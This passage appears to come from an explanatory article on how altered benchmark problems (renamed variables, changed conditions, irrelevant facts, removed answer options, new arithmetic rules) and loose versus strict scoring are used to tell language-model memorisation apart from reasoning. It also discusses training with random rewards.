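The researchers also compared the wording of solutions. After a rename, failed solutions shared less vocabulary with the model's own successful solution than successful ones did, by an average of 0.75 standard deviations. They call this self-inconsistency. However, a solution that goes wrong will often differ from one that went right, whatever caused the mistake. For kernel rewrites, they could compare solutions only with the expert's. The difference was 0.35 standard deviations, not far from the 0.23 that the same comparison gave for renames.

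### Changing the text without changing the mathematics

The Robust Reasoning Benchmark, published by Golikov and colleagues in April 2026, scrambles AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 in 13 ways. The mathematics stays the same, which avoids the problem of rewrites being harder than the originals. Two of the changes resemble renaming. One wraps words and symbols in meaningless labels, so that $p$ becomes $3(p)$, and the other replaces words with their opposites, so that "Let" becomes "Forbid". Other changes mix two problems together or write the text around a grid.

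The eight models generally handled the changes to words well. Averaged over all 13 changes, GPT-5.4 lost 3 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8 percent. The open-weight models Qwen3-30B and Nemotron-7B lost 47 and 53 percent. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52 percent, mostly because of refusals.

Scores fell most when a change split words into separate letters. When AIME 2024 problems were written back and forth along the rows of a grid, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99 percent and Qwen3-30B scored 16 percent. Their scores fell to 65 and about 1 percent when the same text ran up and down the columns.

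A low score may therefore mean only that the model couldn't recover the problem. Decoding also uses tokens (words or pieces of words), and an answer that reached the 32,000-token limit counted as wrong. Golikov and colleagues found separately that open-weight models did worse on a problem when they had just solved others in the same response. Long decoding could similarly interfere with the mathematics.

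GPT-5.4's high score shows that it doesn't depend on seeing a problem in its usual form. But decoding the text recovers the original problem, so the model could still recall the answer or use a familiar shortcut.

Small changes of wording can affect a model's answer even when there is nothing to decode. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) changed either the characters' names or the number format (such as "60%" to "60 percent") in 677 GSM8K problems. They tested three small models from 2023 and 2024 and counted *flips*, where a model solved the original problem but failed the variant.

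| Model | New names | New number format | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% |

These are shares of all the pairs, including any whose original the model had failed, so Mistral-7B must have solved at least 63 percent of the originals in the number group and then failed the variants of most of those. This is a large effect for such a small change, and faulty reasoning might not explain all of it. If the new wording led a model to write "18 dollars" where the scoring program expected "18", that could also count as a flip. Han and colleagues do not report how many originals each model solved, or how many variants it solved after failing the original, so the drop in accuracy is unknown.

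They also estimated which next word each model would predict at each of its layers, the successive steps in which it processes text. In all three models, predictions for the original and the variant diverged earlier when the answer flipped. For Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, they diverged on average at layer 9.1 when the answer flipped and at layer 11.6 when it didn't.

In a second test, Han and colleagues copied the model's internal values from its run on the original problem into its run on the variant, one layer at a time. This restored the right answer in 43 of 60 flips for Llama-3-8B, 3 of 60 for Mistral-7B and none of 60 for Qwen2.5-7B. The same visible failure evidently has different internal patterns in different models. The test shows where a change can restore the answer, but not that the model had confused the names.

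More recent models can be far less sensitive. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 lost only 1.3 points on 1,000 grade-school problems with changed names and numbers, and 1.8 percent of its answers flipped. But *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in computer programs cut GPT-5.2's score from 99.2 to about 76.4 percent, while another leading model's score fell less. Rewriting the programs in other ways that preserved their meaning lowered GPT-5.2's score to about the same level, which suggests that the new names alone don't explain the drop. GPT-5.2 may have relied on recognising the original programs, which either kind of change could have disrupted.

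### Several changes at once

These causes are even harder to separate when a tester combines changes. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) altered 400 olympiad problems to make memorised answers less useful. Their benchmark, IMO-AnswerBench, mixes new names, new numbers, rewording, reformulation and irrelevant facts.

One original asks for the largest value of $x + y + z$ when the three numbers are positive and

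$$16xyz = (x+y)^2(x+z)^2.$$

The answer to the original problem is 4. The altered version replaces $x$, $y$ and $z$ with expressions involving the sides of a triangle, so the solver has to work through unfamiliar algebra. It also adds a factor of 2, which changes the answer to 8. If a model fails, either change could be the cause.

Another alteration replaces a general number $n$ with 25, then adds a set of random integers and a function, both irrelevant to the question. Luong and colleagues chose a specific number to make the pattern harder to guess, but the solver also no longer has to find a general formula. The additions may make the problem harder, so these effects could partly cancel out in the score.

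Luong and colleagues report results before and after the changes for five models.

| Model | Overall, before | Overall, after | Change in combinatorics | Change in number theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 75.0% | 73.1% | −5.9 points | +2.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.7% | 68.2% | −5.0 points | −1.7 points |
| o4-mini (high reasoning) | 71.4% | 67.9% | −6.3 points | +0.2 points |
| o3 | 63.9% | 61.1% | −3.8 points | +0.5 points |
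| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.8% | 23.0% | +2.3 points | 0.0 points |

Every model's overall score fell by between 1.8 and 3.5 points, but three models improved in number theory and Claude Sonnet 4 improved in combinatorics. The paper's text includes a gap of up to 11.2 points for o4-mini, but that model's largest drop in any category is 6.3. The overall drops could reflect less recall, harder algebra or distraction by irrelevant facts, and the gains could be due to chance or easier versions. To find out, testers would need to make each change separately to the same problem and compare the results.

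## Changing a problem so that its usual method fails

Changing the numbers in a problem can reveal that a model remembered the answer, but not that it remembered a procedure that still works with the new numbers. To detect a remembered procedure, the tester has to change the problem so that the same steps give a wrong answer.

Huang and colleagues call a small change of wording a *hard perturbation* if the original solution method no longer works afterward, and a *simple perturbation* if it still does. A kernel rewrite is the opposite of a hard perturbation because it changes the setting and is meant to keep the plan.

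### MATH-Perturb

Twelve PhD students with strong backgrounds in mathematics wrote the variants for MATH-Perturb, a simple and a hard one for each of the 279 problems. Every variant had to stay as close as possible to the original wording and have a different answer. A second annotator checked each answer, and the team rechecked every problem where o1-mini's answer differed from theirs. The hard variants look almost as much like the originals as the simple ones do. When Huang and colleagues ranked all 279 originals by text similarity to each variant, the variant's own original nearly always came first for both kinds.

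They tested 18 models, mostly from 2024, and did not let them run code, because a short search program would solve many of the problems. Seventeen of the models scored between 10 and 25 percentage points lower on the hard variants than on the simple ones, including o1-mini, which scored 16.5 points lower. The exception, MetaMath-13B, had scored only 7.5 percent on the simple variants.

The round-table problem shows how an old method can reappear. Its hard variant adds a speaking order and requires the second speaker to sit next to both of the other speakers, which lowers the answer from 1/12 to 1/36.

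In one of its failed solutions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet states both new conditions correctly and infers that all three people must sit in consecutive seats. The inference is correct, but consecutive seats don't guarantee that the new conditions hold. Suppose Ann, Bo and Cy sit side by side in that order, and Ann speaks first, Cy second and Bo third. Their seats are consecutive, but Ann and Cy are not neighbours. The model treats the new conditions as equivalent to the old one and follows the original solution to 1/12.

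The solver can still use the old method here and only has to multiply its result by the one-in-three chance that the middle person speaks second. The model mistakenly stopped before this multiplication, where the original solution ends.

Sometimes a model solves the new problem but answers the old question. Another original asks for all integers $n$ that satisfy

$$\lfloor n^2/4 \rfloor - \lfloor n/2 \rfloor^2 = 2,$$

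where the brackets mean rounding down. The only one is 5. The hard variant replaces 4 and 2 on the left with 9 and 3, and asks for the smallest $n$. o1-mini correctly found that 10 and 13 both satisfy the new equation, but gave both of them as its answer instead of just 10. It made this mistake in 5 of 20 trials and was right in the other 15. Huang and colleagues regard this as memorising what the original asked for. The mathematics was sound, though, so careless reading would explain the mistake equally well.

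In all, o1-mini failed 56 hard variants after solving the original, the simple variant or both. The estimate that memorisation caused 40 percent of its errors, and 25 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, comes from reading only 20 error cases. If there were 20 for each model, those percentages correspond to eight errors for o1-mini and five for Claude. Even if the cases were chosen at random, the true share could be anywhere from about 19 to 64 percent for o1-mini and from 9 to 49 percent for Claude, so the difference between the models could easily be due to chance. The estimate also implies that most of o1-mini's errors had other causes, such as algebra slips or missed cases.

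### Training problems as a control

Developers may train models on MATH's training set but are not supposed to train them on its test set. MATH-Perturb takes 164 problems from the training set and 115 from the test set, so a tester can compare a model's results on problems it was probably trained on with its results on similar problems that may be new to it. The table gives the percentage solved in each group.

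| Model | Original, training | Original, test | Simple, training | Simple, test | Hard, training | Hard, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 93.9 | 94.8 | 93.3 | 97.4 | 79.3 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 68.9 | 64.3 | 61.0 | 63.5 | 37.8 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1 | 24.3 | 35.4 | 26.1 | 11.0 | 8.7 |
| MetaMath-13B | 32.3 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 7.8 | 4.9 | 7.0 |

Results from MetaMath-13B, a specialised mathematics model, show how this control can rule out harder variants as the cause of a lower score. The model solved 53 of the 164 training problems (32.3 percent) but only 12 of their simple variants, which is close to its success rate on the test set. The simple changes did not make the test problems harder for it, since it solved 6 of the 115 originals and 9 of their simple variants. Most of its score on the training problems must therefore have come from familiarity with those particular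 problems.

A test score of 5.2 percent can't fall far, so the comparison isn't perfect. But MetaMath also scored 27 points higher on the original training problems than on the original test problems, which suggests it was familiar with the training problems. o1-mini did about equally well on both sets. Llama-3.1-8B shows a milder version of MetaMath's pattern.

The control gives a different result for the hard variants. o1-mini scored lower on these than on the simple variants, by 14 points for the training problems and 20 for the test problems. If it had failed because it memorised particular training problems, the drop should have been larger on the training set. A habit learned from a whole type of problem would affect both sets, and so would extra difficulty. This comparison is also less conclusive than MetaMath's, because the test problems are on the internet too and o1-mini may have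 seen both sets.

### Whether the hard variants are simply harder

Extra difficulty is a serious rival explanation for lower scores on the hard variants, because Huang and colleagues defined a hard variant as one that needs deeper understanding and harder skills. They typically raised the degree of a polynomial, made a number too large for trial and error, or removed a symmetry that had simplified the original. A student who had never seen the originals would probably also do worse on such problems.

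The wrong answers help distinguish between the explanations. If the variants are simply more difficult, the model should make many kinds of mistakes. If it applies the old method to the same numbers, it should repeat the old answer, but only on hard variants, because the old method gives the correct new answer on simple ones. If it remembers the old answer, it could wrongly repeat it on either kind of variant.

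Pooled across the nine proprietary models, the published counts show that 4.3 percent of errors on simple variants repeated the original answer, compared with 9.4 percent on hard variants. For the nine open-weight models, the rates were 4.6 and 5.0 percent. The proprietary models, which include all the strongest ones, seem to rely on the original problem more often when its method no longer works. Repeated answers make up less than a tenth of their errors, but this count misses cases where the old method gives a new wrong answer because the numbers have also changed.

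Huang and colleagues also showed each model the original problem and its solution as an example before asking the variant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 58.4 to 83.2 percent on the simple variants and from 38.7 to 49.5 percent on the hard ones. On the hard variants, o1-mini's score stayed the same because it solved 24 problems it had failed before and failed 24 it had solved. Huang and colleagues attribute the new failures to the misleading example. But o1-mini's answers also varied when it saw the same problem repeatedly, as the 20 trials of the rounding problem show. Some of the 48 changes would therefore have happened anyway, and another run without the example would have shown how many.

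*Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), which used elementary problems with subtly changed conditions, also found that examples helped only partly. Showing models the original problem, or other changed problems, generally raised their scores, but a gap of more than 30 percent remained between these scores and those on the original problems.

If models keep using the old method, their solutions to the hard variants should resemble their solutions to the originals. *SHAPE of Thinking* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the 115 test-set problems. A language model divided each solution into steps and labelled them by type, such as splitting into cases, working backwards or trying small examples. The researchers measured how much the mix of types differed between the original and each variant, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common).

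| Model | Original | Simple | Hard | Difference in steps, simple | Difference in steps, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 96.0% | 94.0% | 84.0% | 0.043 | 0.066 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% | 0.047 | 0.070 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 92.0% | 95.0% | 71.0% | 0.049 | 0.072 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 97.0% | 94.0% | 76.0% | 0.041 | 0.065 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.7% | 58.3% | 31.3% | 0.152 | 0.253 |
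| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 69.6% | 40.9% | 0.197 | 0.231 |

All six models scored lower on the hard variants but also changed their mix of steps more. The difference was already visible in the first five steps. Song and colleagues conclude that a drop in accuracy does not by itself show that a model kept its old approach, though the model may still reuse particular techniques where they don't apply.

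The measure is too coarse to rule out such reuse. The averages include correct solutions, so they could hide a minority of cases in which the model repeated the old method. The labels describe only general types of step, so counting trios at the round table could get the same labels whether or not the solver considers the speaking order. A harder problem may also lead a model to try more things, which would change the mix of step types even if the model started from the wrong method.

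Making the changed problem easier than the original avoids the objection about difficulty. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) does this with 30 popular riddles. In one, the solver has to explain how a cowboy can arrive in town on a Friday, stay three days and leave on Friday. The answer is that his horse is named Friday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the days add up without a trick.

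Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9 percent on the genuine riddles and 50.7 percent on the altered ones, and every model did worse on the altered ones. A hundred people scored 50.5 percent on the genuine riddles and 80.5 percent on the altered ones. In 90.8 percent of their errors on the altered riddles, the models had looked for a trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and usually switched to a literal answer when it should have.

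Fascendini and colleagues also linked the failures to memory. They gave each model the first 40 percent of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more accurately a model continued a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that a familiar solution can keep a model from finding a simple one.

None of the models used extended reasoning, and they were told to give an answer with a one-sentence explanation, so the results may not hold for models that work through a problem first. Another limit is that the altered text still includes the question "How is that possible?", which suggests there is a trick, although most people were not misled by it.

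Models trained to reason at length also fall back on familiar solutions. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) added conditions to 84 competition problems and wrote 80 altered versions of well-known puzzles, often making the answer trivial. Fibonacci's puzzle asks how a rabbit population grows from a pair that breeds every month. In the altered version, the pair is permanently infertile, so the population never changes. One reasoning model dismissed this condition as too trivial, interpreted "permanently" as "temporarily" and calculated the usual growth.

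To distinguish such cases from misreading, Jang and colleagues had another model judge whether the early part of each solution reflected the new condition. On the altered AIME problems, it did in 82 percent of attempts by the reasoning model QwQ-32B and 76 percent of attempts by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model of the same size. Among those attempts, however, QwQ-32B reached the right answer less often, in 49 percent of cases against 59 percent. Both accuracy figures have a margin of error of about seven points, so this difference could be due to chance, but the altered MATH problems gave a similar result.

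A tester can also make every method fail by adding a condition that contradicts the rest of the problem. The right response is then to say that there is no solution. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) gave two small models 164 such versions of American competition problems. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B never pointed out the contradiction in 274 attempts, and in 44 percent of them it gave the answer to the original problem. Qwen3.5-4B instead used up its limit of 16,000 tokens in 79 percent of its attempts.

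A model that recalled the answer or procedure would be expected to give the original answer. But a solver who assumes that every competition problem has an answer might also give it, treating the contradiction as a misprint. In a separate test, Ishraq and colleagues found that Qwen noticed inserted contradictions somewhat less often in problems whose text was more familiar to it. The relationship was weak, and problem length explained part of it.

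### Adding facts that don't matter

Another change adds an irrelevant fact to the problem without changing the correct calculation. This can expose the shortcut of using every number in a problem, which often works because school exercises rarely contain unneeded numbers. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2024) introduces a set of such problems called GSM-NoOp, where "no-op" means that the extra fact requires no operation.

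In a well-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190 (44 + 58 + 88), because the smaller kiwis still count. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five and answered 185.

Every model lost accuracy. The small model Phi-3-mini had the largest drop, more than 65 percent, and GPT-4o fell from 94.9 to 63.0 percent. The researchers then put eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt, all without the irrelevant fact. These examples showed exactly which calculation to do, but they made no clear difference for the main models tested. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models probably match patterns from their training data rather than reason formally.

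The conclusion depends on the added facts being clearly irrelevant. Someone who reads that five of the kiwis were small may reasonably wonder why the problem mentions their size, and decide not to count them.

A replication in March 2026 examined this issue with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp problems, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 add a clause to each of 1,000 problems, which gave 945 usable ones. Accuracy on these fell about as much as it had in 2024. GPT-5.5 then checked each clause and classified only 117 of the 945 as truly irrelevant. Accuracy on those 117 problems fell by no more than about two points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

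Some of the rejected clauses could easily change the answer. In one, a review had confirmed three of a basketball player's baskets as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. A model that adjusts the score is marked wrong, although its interpretation of the problem may be better than the one the reference answer is based on. In a clause that passed the check, buyers of 50 or more anchors get a discount, but the customer in the problem buys fewer.

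The similar drop before filtering makes it plausible that Apple's own clauses were ambiguous, but the replication can't show this because it used different clauses. The two auditors also agreed poorly, scoring 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.5 kept 12 percent of the clauses and Claude Opus kept 36 percent. The drop was indistinguishable from zero whichever auditor chose the problems, so the main result doesn't depend on which auditor was right.

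Another weakness is that both auditors were language models. They may have kept the clauses that a language model easily recognises as irrelevant, which would explain why other models ignored them. Human readers would give a more independent standard. A sample of 117 could also miss a drop of a few points, though not one of 30. Still, the original result is no longer good evidence that leading models use numbers blindly, because ambiguous clauses can produce a drop of the same size.

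### Removing the correct option

In a multiple-choice test, a model may recognise the right option without working anything out. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, removed that possibility by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers", so the model must reject every remaining option. They did this in both English and Spanish, to 13,346 questions from MMLU, a public benchmark covering 57 subjects, and to 950 questions from Spanish university entrance exams that had never been public.

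On average, models lost 57 percent of their original accuracy on MMLU and 50 percent on the private exams. The table shows the accuracy of four of the models on the English MMLU questions.

| Model | Original options | Correct option removed |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66% | 9% |

The researchers interpret large drops as evidence that models rely on memory. But random guessing among four options would score 25 percent, so GPT-3.5-Turbo, which scored 9 percent, must have been avoiding the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that this is because "none of the others" is common in exams but seldom correct. A model that has learned this would lose marks even on questions it understands. Adding the phrase as a wrong option, while keeping the correct answer, would help show how strongly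 each model avoids it.

Models lost nearly as much on the private exams, so recall of published questions also explains little of the drop. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1-70B, lost the least, which suggests that checking the options one by one helps. The researchers did not ask for step-by-step working or test any people, so it's unclear how much of the loss is specific to language models.

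### Changing the rules of arithmetic

*MatheMagic* changes the rules of arithmetic so that ordinary calculation fails. It takes calculations from GSM8K and applies one of nine new rules. For example, 123 + 10 becomes 1,230 if the plus sign means multiplication, and 138 if every result goes up by five. A program generates new problems from a random seed, and the researchers used five sets of 405 problems. They either stated the rule or gave only examples from which the model had to infer it.

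Most models were better at applying a new rule than at working it out from examples. GPT-4o-mini scored 71.4 percent when given the rule and no examples, but 47.3 percent when given 512 examples and no rule. GPT-5 was an exception, scoring 83.7 percent with the rule and 87.7 percent with the examples.

About a fifth of the problems have the same answer under the old and new rules. For instance, 2 + 2 is still 4 when plus and times are swapped. These problems make up the coincidence set, and they are why most models scored close to 20 percent when given neither the rule nor any examples. One of the nine rules shifts the digits of each number around in a circle, and ordinary arithmetic still gives the right answer 65 percent of the time under that rule. Qwen2.5 72B's score under this rule stayed the same however many examples it was given, which suggests that it was using ordinary arithmetic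 throughout. When the coincidence set is excluded, the model's overall score with 512 examples falls from 51.3 to 44.1 percent.

Some of the new rules are also hard to carry out. When the result had to be in a different number base, Qwen2.5 72B was right only 43.6 percent of the time, even when it was told the base and given 512 examples. A low score on that rule is therefore weak evidence that the model fell back on the usual method.

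To separate the two causes, the researchers replaced the operators with meaningless letters, so that 5 + 4 became 5 A 4. The model still had to work out each symbol's meaning from examples, and the arithmetic was just as easy, but the letters had no familiar meaning to override. With 512 examples, Qwen2.5 72B scored 99.6 percent with letters and 44.5 percent when familiar operators had swapped meanings. The gap was 47 to 58 points for three smaller Qwen2.5 models. Difficulty can't easily explain gaps that large, so the old meanings were probably interfering. The models are from 2024, and the published comparison does not include GPT-5.

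## Scoring several variants of one problem

A tester who poses five variants of a problem has to combine five results into one score. Researchers use two rules for this, which produce very different scores for a model that makes occasional slips. Some published figures on memorisation depend heavily on which rule the researchers chose.

### Loose and strict scores

The *loose score* is average accuracy over all the variants of a problem. The *strict score* gives credit for a problem only if the model solves every variant. Suppose a problem has $K$ variants, the model solves variant $k$ with probability $p_k$, and its slips on different variants are independent. The expected scores are then

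$$\text{loose} = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \cdots + p_K}{K}, \qquad \text{strict} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_K,$$

and a benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

The strict score is useful for detecting a method that works only for some numbers. A model that always solves four variants and always fails the fifth has a loose score of 80 percent but a strict score of 0. But the strict score also falls when a model is merely unreliable.

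Three models could each solve 80 percent of the original problems in different ways. The first has memorized none of them and solves any instance with probability 0.8. The second solves every version of 80 percent of the problems and no version of the rest. The third solves half of the problems by a valid method and has memorized the published answers to another 30 percent.

| Model | Original, one try | Loose, five variants | Strict, five variants |
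|---|---|---|---|
| Slips on one instance in five | 80% | 80% | 33% |
| Always solves the same problems | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Remembers some of the answers | 80% | 50% | 50% |

The first model's strict score is $0.8^5$, or 33 percent. A tester who compared strict scores with the original scores would suspect this model of memorising more than the third, though only the third memorised anything. A tester who used the loose scores would correctly suspect the third model.

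Real models usually fall between the first two, because they find some problems easy and others hard. If a model is equally likely to solve every variant of a given problem, its strict score over five variants can be anywhere from the fifth power of its loose score up to the loose score itself. With a loose score of 80 percent, the strict score could be anywhere from about 33 to 80 percent, even if the model has no memory of the originals.

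The same arithmetic applies to the reasoning gap of Functional MATH. A model that solves each instance with probability $p$ solves the original and all three snapshots with probability $p^4$, so its gap is $1 - p^3$. For $p = 0.8$ the gap is 49 percent. By Srivastava and colleagues' reading of the gap, about half of this model's success would seem to come from memory.

Slips that are equally likely on every problem a model can solve are a poor explanation for GPT-4's gap, although they could produce its published scores of 26.0 percent on the originals and 10.8 percent on the functional test. A model would get those scores if it had a 74.7 percent chance on each problem in 34.8 percent of the set and no chance on the others. But that model's gap would grow from 25 percent with one snapshot to 44 percent with two and 58 percent with three, whereas GPT-4's gap barely grew after the first.

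A different model without memory comes closer. Suppose it always solves 10.7 percent of the problems and has a 17 percent chance of solving each of the others. Its gap would be 49 percent after one snapshot, 57 after two and 58 after three. Most of its losses would be problems that it solved once by luck. Exposing such luck is a legitimate aim, but a single run of the originals can't distinguish luck from memorisation.

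### Giving the original the same test

The tester can fix this by running the original as many times as there are variants and scoring it in the same two ways. The tester then compares the loose score with the original's average accuracy, and the strict score with the share of originals that the model solves every time. The first model in the table would have a loose score of 80 percent and a strict score of 33 percent on both the originals and the variants, so the apparent drop would disappear. The third would still drop on both scores, from 80 percent on the originals to 50 percent on the variants.

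The model has to choose its words with some randomness during these runs. If it always picks the most probable next word, it will give nearly the same solution to the original problem each time, and its answers to that problem will look more reliable than they are.

It also helps to run a single variant several times. *DynaMath* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses programs to generate ten variants of each of 501 questions, most of which depend on a picture, such as a graph. It calls the loose score average-case accuracy and the strict score worst-case accuracy. For all 14 models tested, worst-case accuracy was at most about half of average-case accuracy. That ratio is hard to interpret by itself, because a model with a 90 percent chance of solving each variant would solve all ten only about 35 percent of the time.

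Zou and colleagues therefore also measured *repetition consistency*, the share of repeated runs in which the model gives the same answer, whether right or wrong. One question shows a graph of $|x - a|$ and asks whether the function is differentiable at $x = 0$. The graph has a sharp corner at $x = a$, so the function is differentiable at 0 unless $a = 0$. GPT-4o answered one variant correctly with 100 percent consistency and another incorrectly with 90 percent consistency. The researchers then tried eight more variants with the corner away from 0. In seven of them, GPT-4o placed the corner at 0 and answered incorrectly.

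Occasional slips can't explain an error that recurs in nine runs out of ten. The pattern is consistent with a shortcut, since the most familiar absolute-value graph, $|x|$, has its corner at 0. The model could also be misreading the picture. A version of the problem that stated the formula in words would help distinguish these explanations.

### What the drops in VAR-MATH mean

VAR-MATH reports both scores. Yao and colleagues started from 40 problems in AMC23, a set from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, and 30 problems each from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. They could write templates for 37, 24 and 25 of these, and posed up to five variants per template. The two AIME tests contain 126 and 130 questions, which is exactly five for each template plus one for each remaining problem, so the problems without a template probably stayed in the test unchanged.

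The models with 7 or 32 billion parameters answered each question 16 times. A program computes the scores by drawing one of the 16 answers to each variant at random, checking whether the drawn answers are right, and repeating this many times. The averages approach the values given by the two formulas above, with $p_k$ equal to the share of the 16 answers that were right. A variant that a model solved in 12 of 16 tries multiplies the strict score by 0.75. This resampling makes the scores steadier, but it doesn't remove the effect of slips.

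| Test | Model | Original | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC23 | Qwen2.5-MATH-7B | 36.9% | 22.7% | 2.0% |
| AMC23 | Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 73.9% | 72.0% | 57.0% |
| AMC23 | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 92.3% | 85.7% | 69.8% |
| AIME 2024 | o4-mini-high | 91.8% | 89.0% | 78.1% |
| AIME 2025 | o4-mini-high | 93.4% | 87.0% | 76.7% |

Yao and colleagues recommend the strict score as the main measure and compare it with average accuracy on the original problems. By that comparison, Qwen2.5-MATH-7B lost 94.5 percent of its AMC23 score, falling from 36.9 to 2.0 percent. Only the drop from 36.9 percent to the loose score of 22.7 percent can indicate memorization, because it compares one average with another. The rest of the drop comes from requiring five right answers instead of one.

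This model's rate of solving an AMC23 original five times out of five is not reported. Given its average of 36.9 percent, the rate could be anywhere from 0.7 to 36.9 percent. At the low end, its 2.0 percent on the variants would not be a drop. Having the model answer the originals repeatedly would measure the rate without requiring any new problems.

For o4-mini-high on AIME 2024, the corresponding drop is 2.8 points, less than the 2.9-point standard deviation the researchers report for its original score. The other 10.9 points come from the strict rule. If the model had been equally likely to fail every question, its strict score would have been about 56 percent. It actually scored 78.1 percent, so its failures were concentrated on certain problems, as expected when some are harder than others.

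Even the drop in the loose score measures memory imperfectly. New numbers can make the arithmetic harder, which would increase the drop. Some templates would reduce it because their variants include the original numbers. For example, one problem involves the equation $(y-x)^2 = 4y^2$, and its template replaces the 4 with 4, 9, 16, 25 or 36. If all five appear in the test, a model that repeats the original answer is right on one variant in five.

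The abstract reports average declines of 47.9, 58.8 and 72.9 percent on the three tests. These are the strict declines of the six models with 7 billion parameters. The same six models' loose scores declined far less:

| Average decline of six 7B models | AMC23 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 47.9% | 58.8% | 72.9% |
| Loose | 15% | 16% | 14% |

Only the strict decline grows from test to test, and difficulty explains this better than memorization does. If memorization were the main cause, the decline should be smallest on AIME 2025, the newest contest and the one models had the least chance to see in training. The six models solved about 62 percent of the AMC23 originals on average but only 16 percent of the AIME 2025 originals, and the less often a model succeeds, the larger its strict decline.

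Yao and colleagues use the loose scores to look for contamination, and they attribute the rest of the decline to unstable reasoning. Their conclusion that reinforcement learning may reinforce memorisation is less secure. Qwen2.5-MATH-7B is the only one of the six models without this extra training, yet it lost a larger share of its loose score on AMC23 and AIME 2025 than any of the other five.

### Random rewards and benchmark scores

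Yao and colleagues designed VAR-MATH in response to a strange result about reinforcement learning. In this training, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program rewards some of them, normally those with correct final answers, and the model becomes more likely to write similar solutions. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave out the rewards at random, regardless of whether the answers were correct. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved by 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded.

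If random rewards can raise a score almost as much as correct rewards, a higher score after training is weak evidence that a model has learned a better method. The model might instead have become more likely to produce answers it had memorised.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, first tested how much of the benchmark the model could reproduce. They gave it the start of a problem, such as "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", and had it write the rest. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of the same family, completed this one word for word with "$2^{24}$ a perfect $n$th power?" and then gave the right answer, 7. The table shows the results when the models were given the first 60 percent of each problem. LiveMathBench is a collection released in May 2025, after the models.

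| Model | Problems | Rest of the text reproduced exactly | Right answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 1.0% |

This is strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen many of the MATH-500 problems, but it doesn't show that random rewards worked by helping the model recall them. To test that, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. The model can't have memorised these problems, because they didn't exist when its developers trained it.

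The researchers trained the model on 700 expressions and tested it on 300 others. They did this once with five-step expressions and once with ten-step ones. Correct rewards steadily improved the model's results until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought at most small gains, which faded in the ten-step version. Rewarding wrong answers and penalising right ones made performance collapse.

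Because the answers have many decimals, the researchers replaced the usual all-or-nothing reward with one that grows as the answer gets closer:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right),$$

where $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ is the correct one and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. This has a familiar weakness. One of their examples is $45^2 + 81^2$ plus a complicated middle term worth only about 0.0004. A model that ignored the middle term would answer 8,586 and receive a reward of 0.9998.

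Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the gains on MATH-500. They argue that if the cause were Qwen's general mathematical strength, random rewards should also have helped with the new expressions. But those expressions are long calculations, which differ from competition problems in more than being new. A model might have unused skill in algebra that almost any training would bring out, but none in ten-step arithmetic. A closer comparison would test the model on the MATH-500 problems and on variants of them, before and after training with random rewards. Memory would raise scores only on the originals, while an unused skill would raise scores on the variants too.

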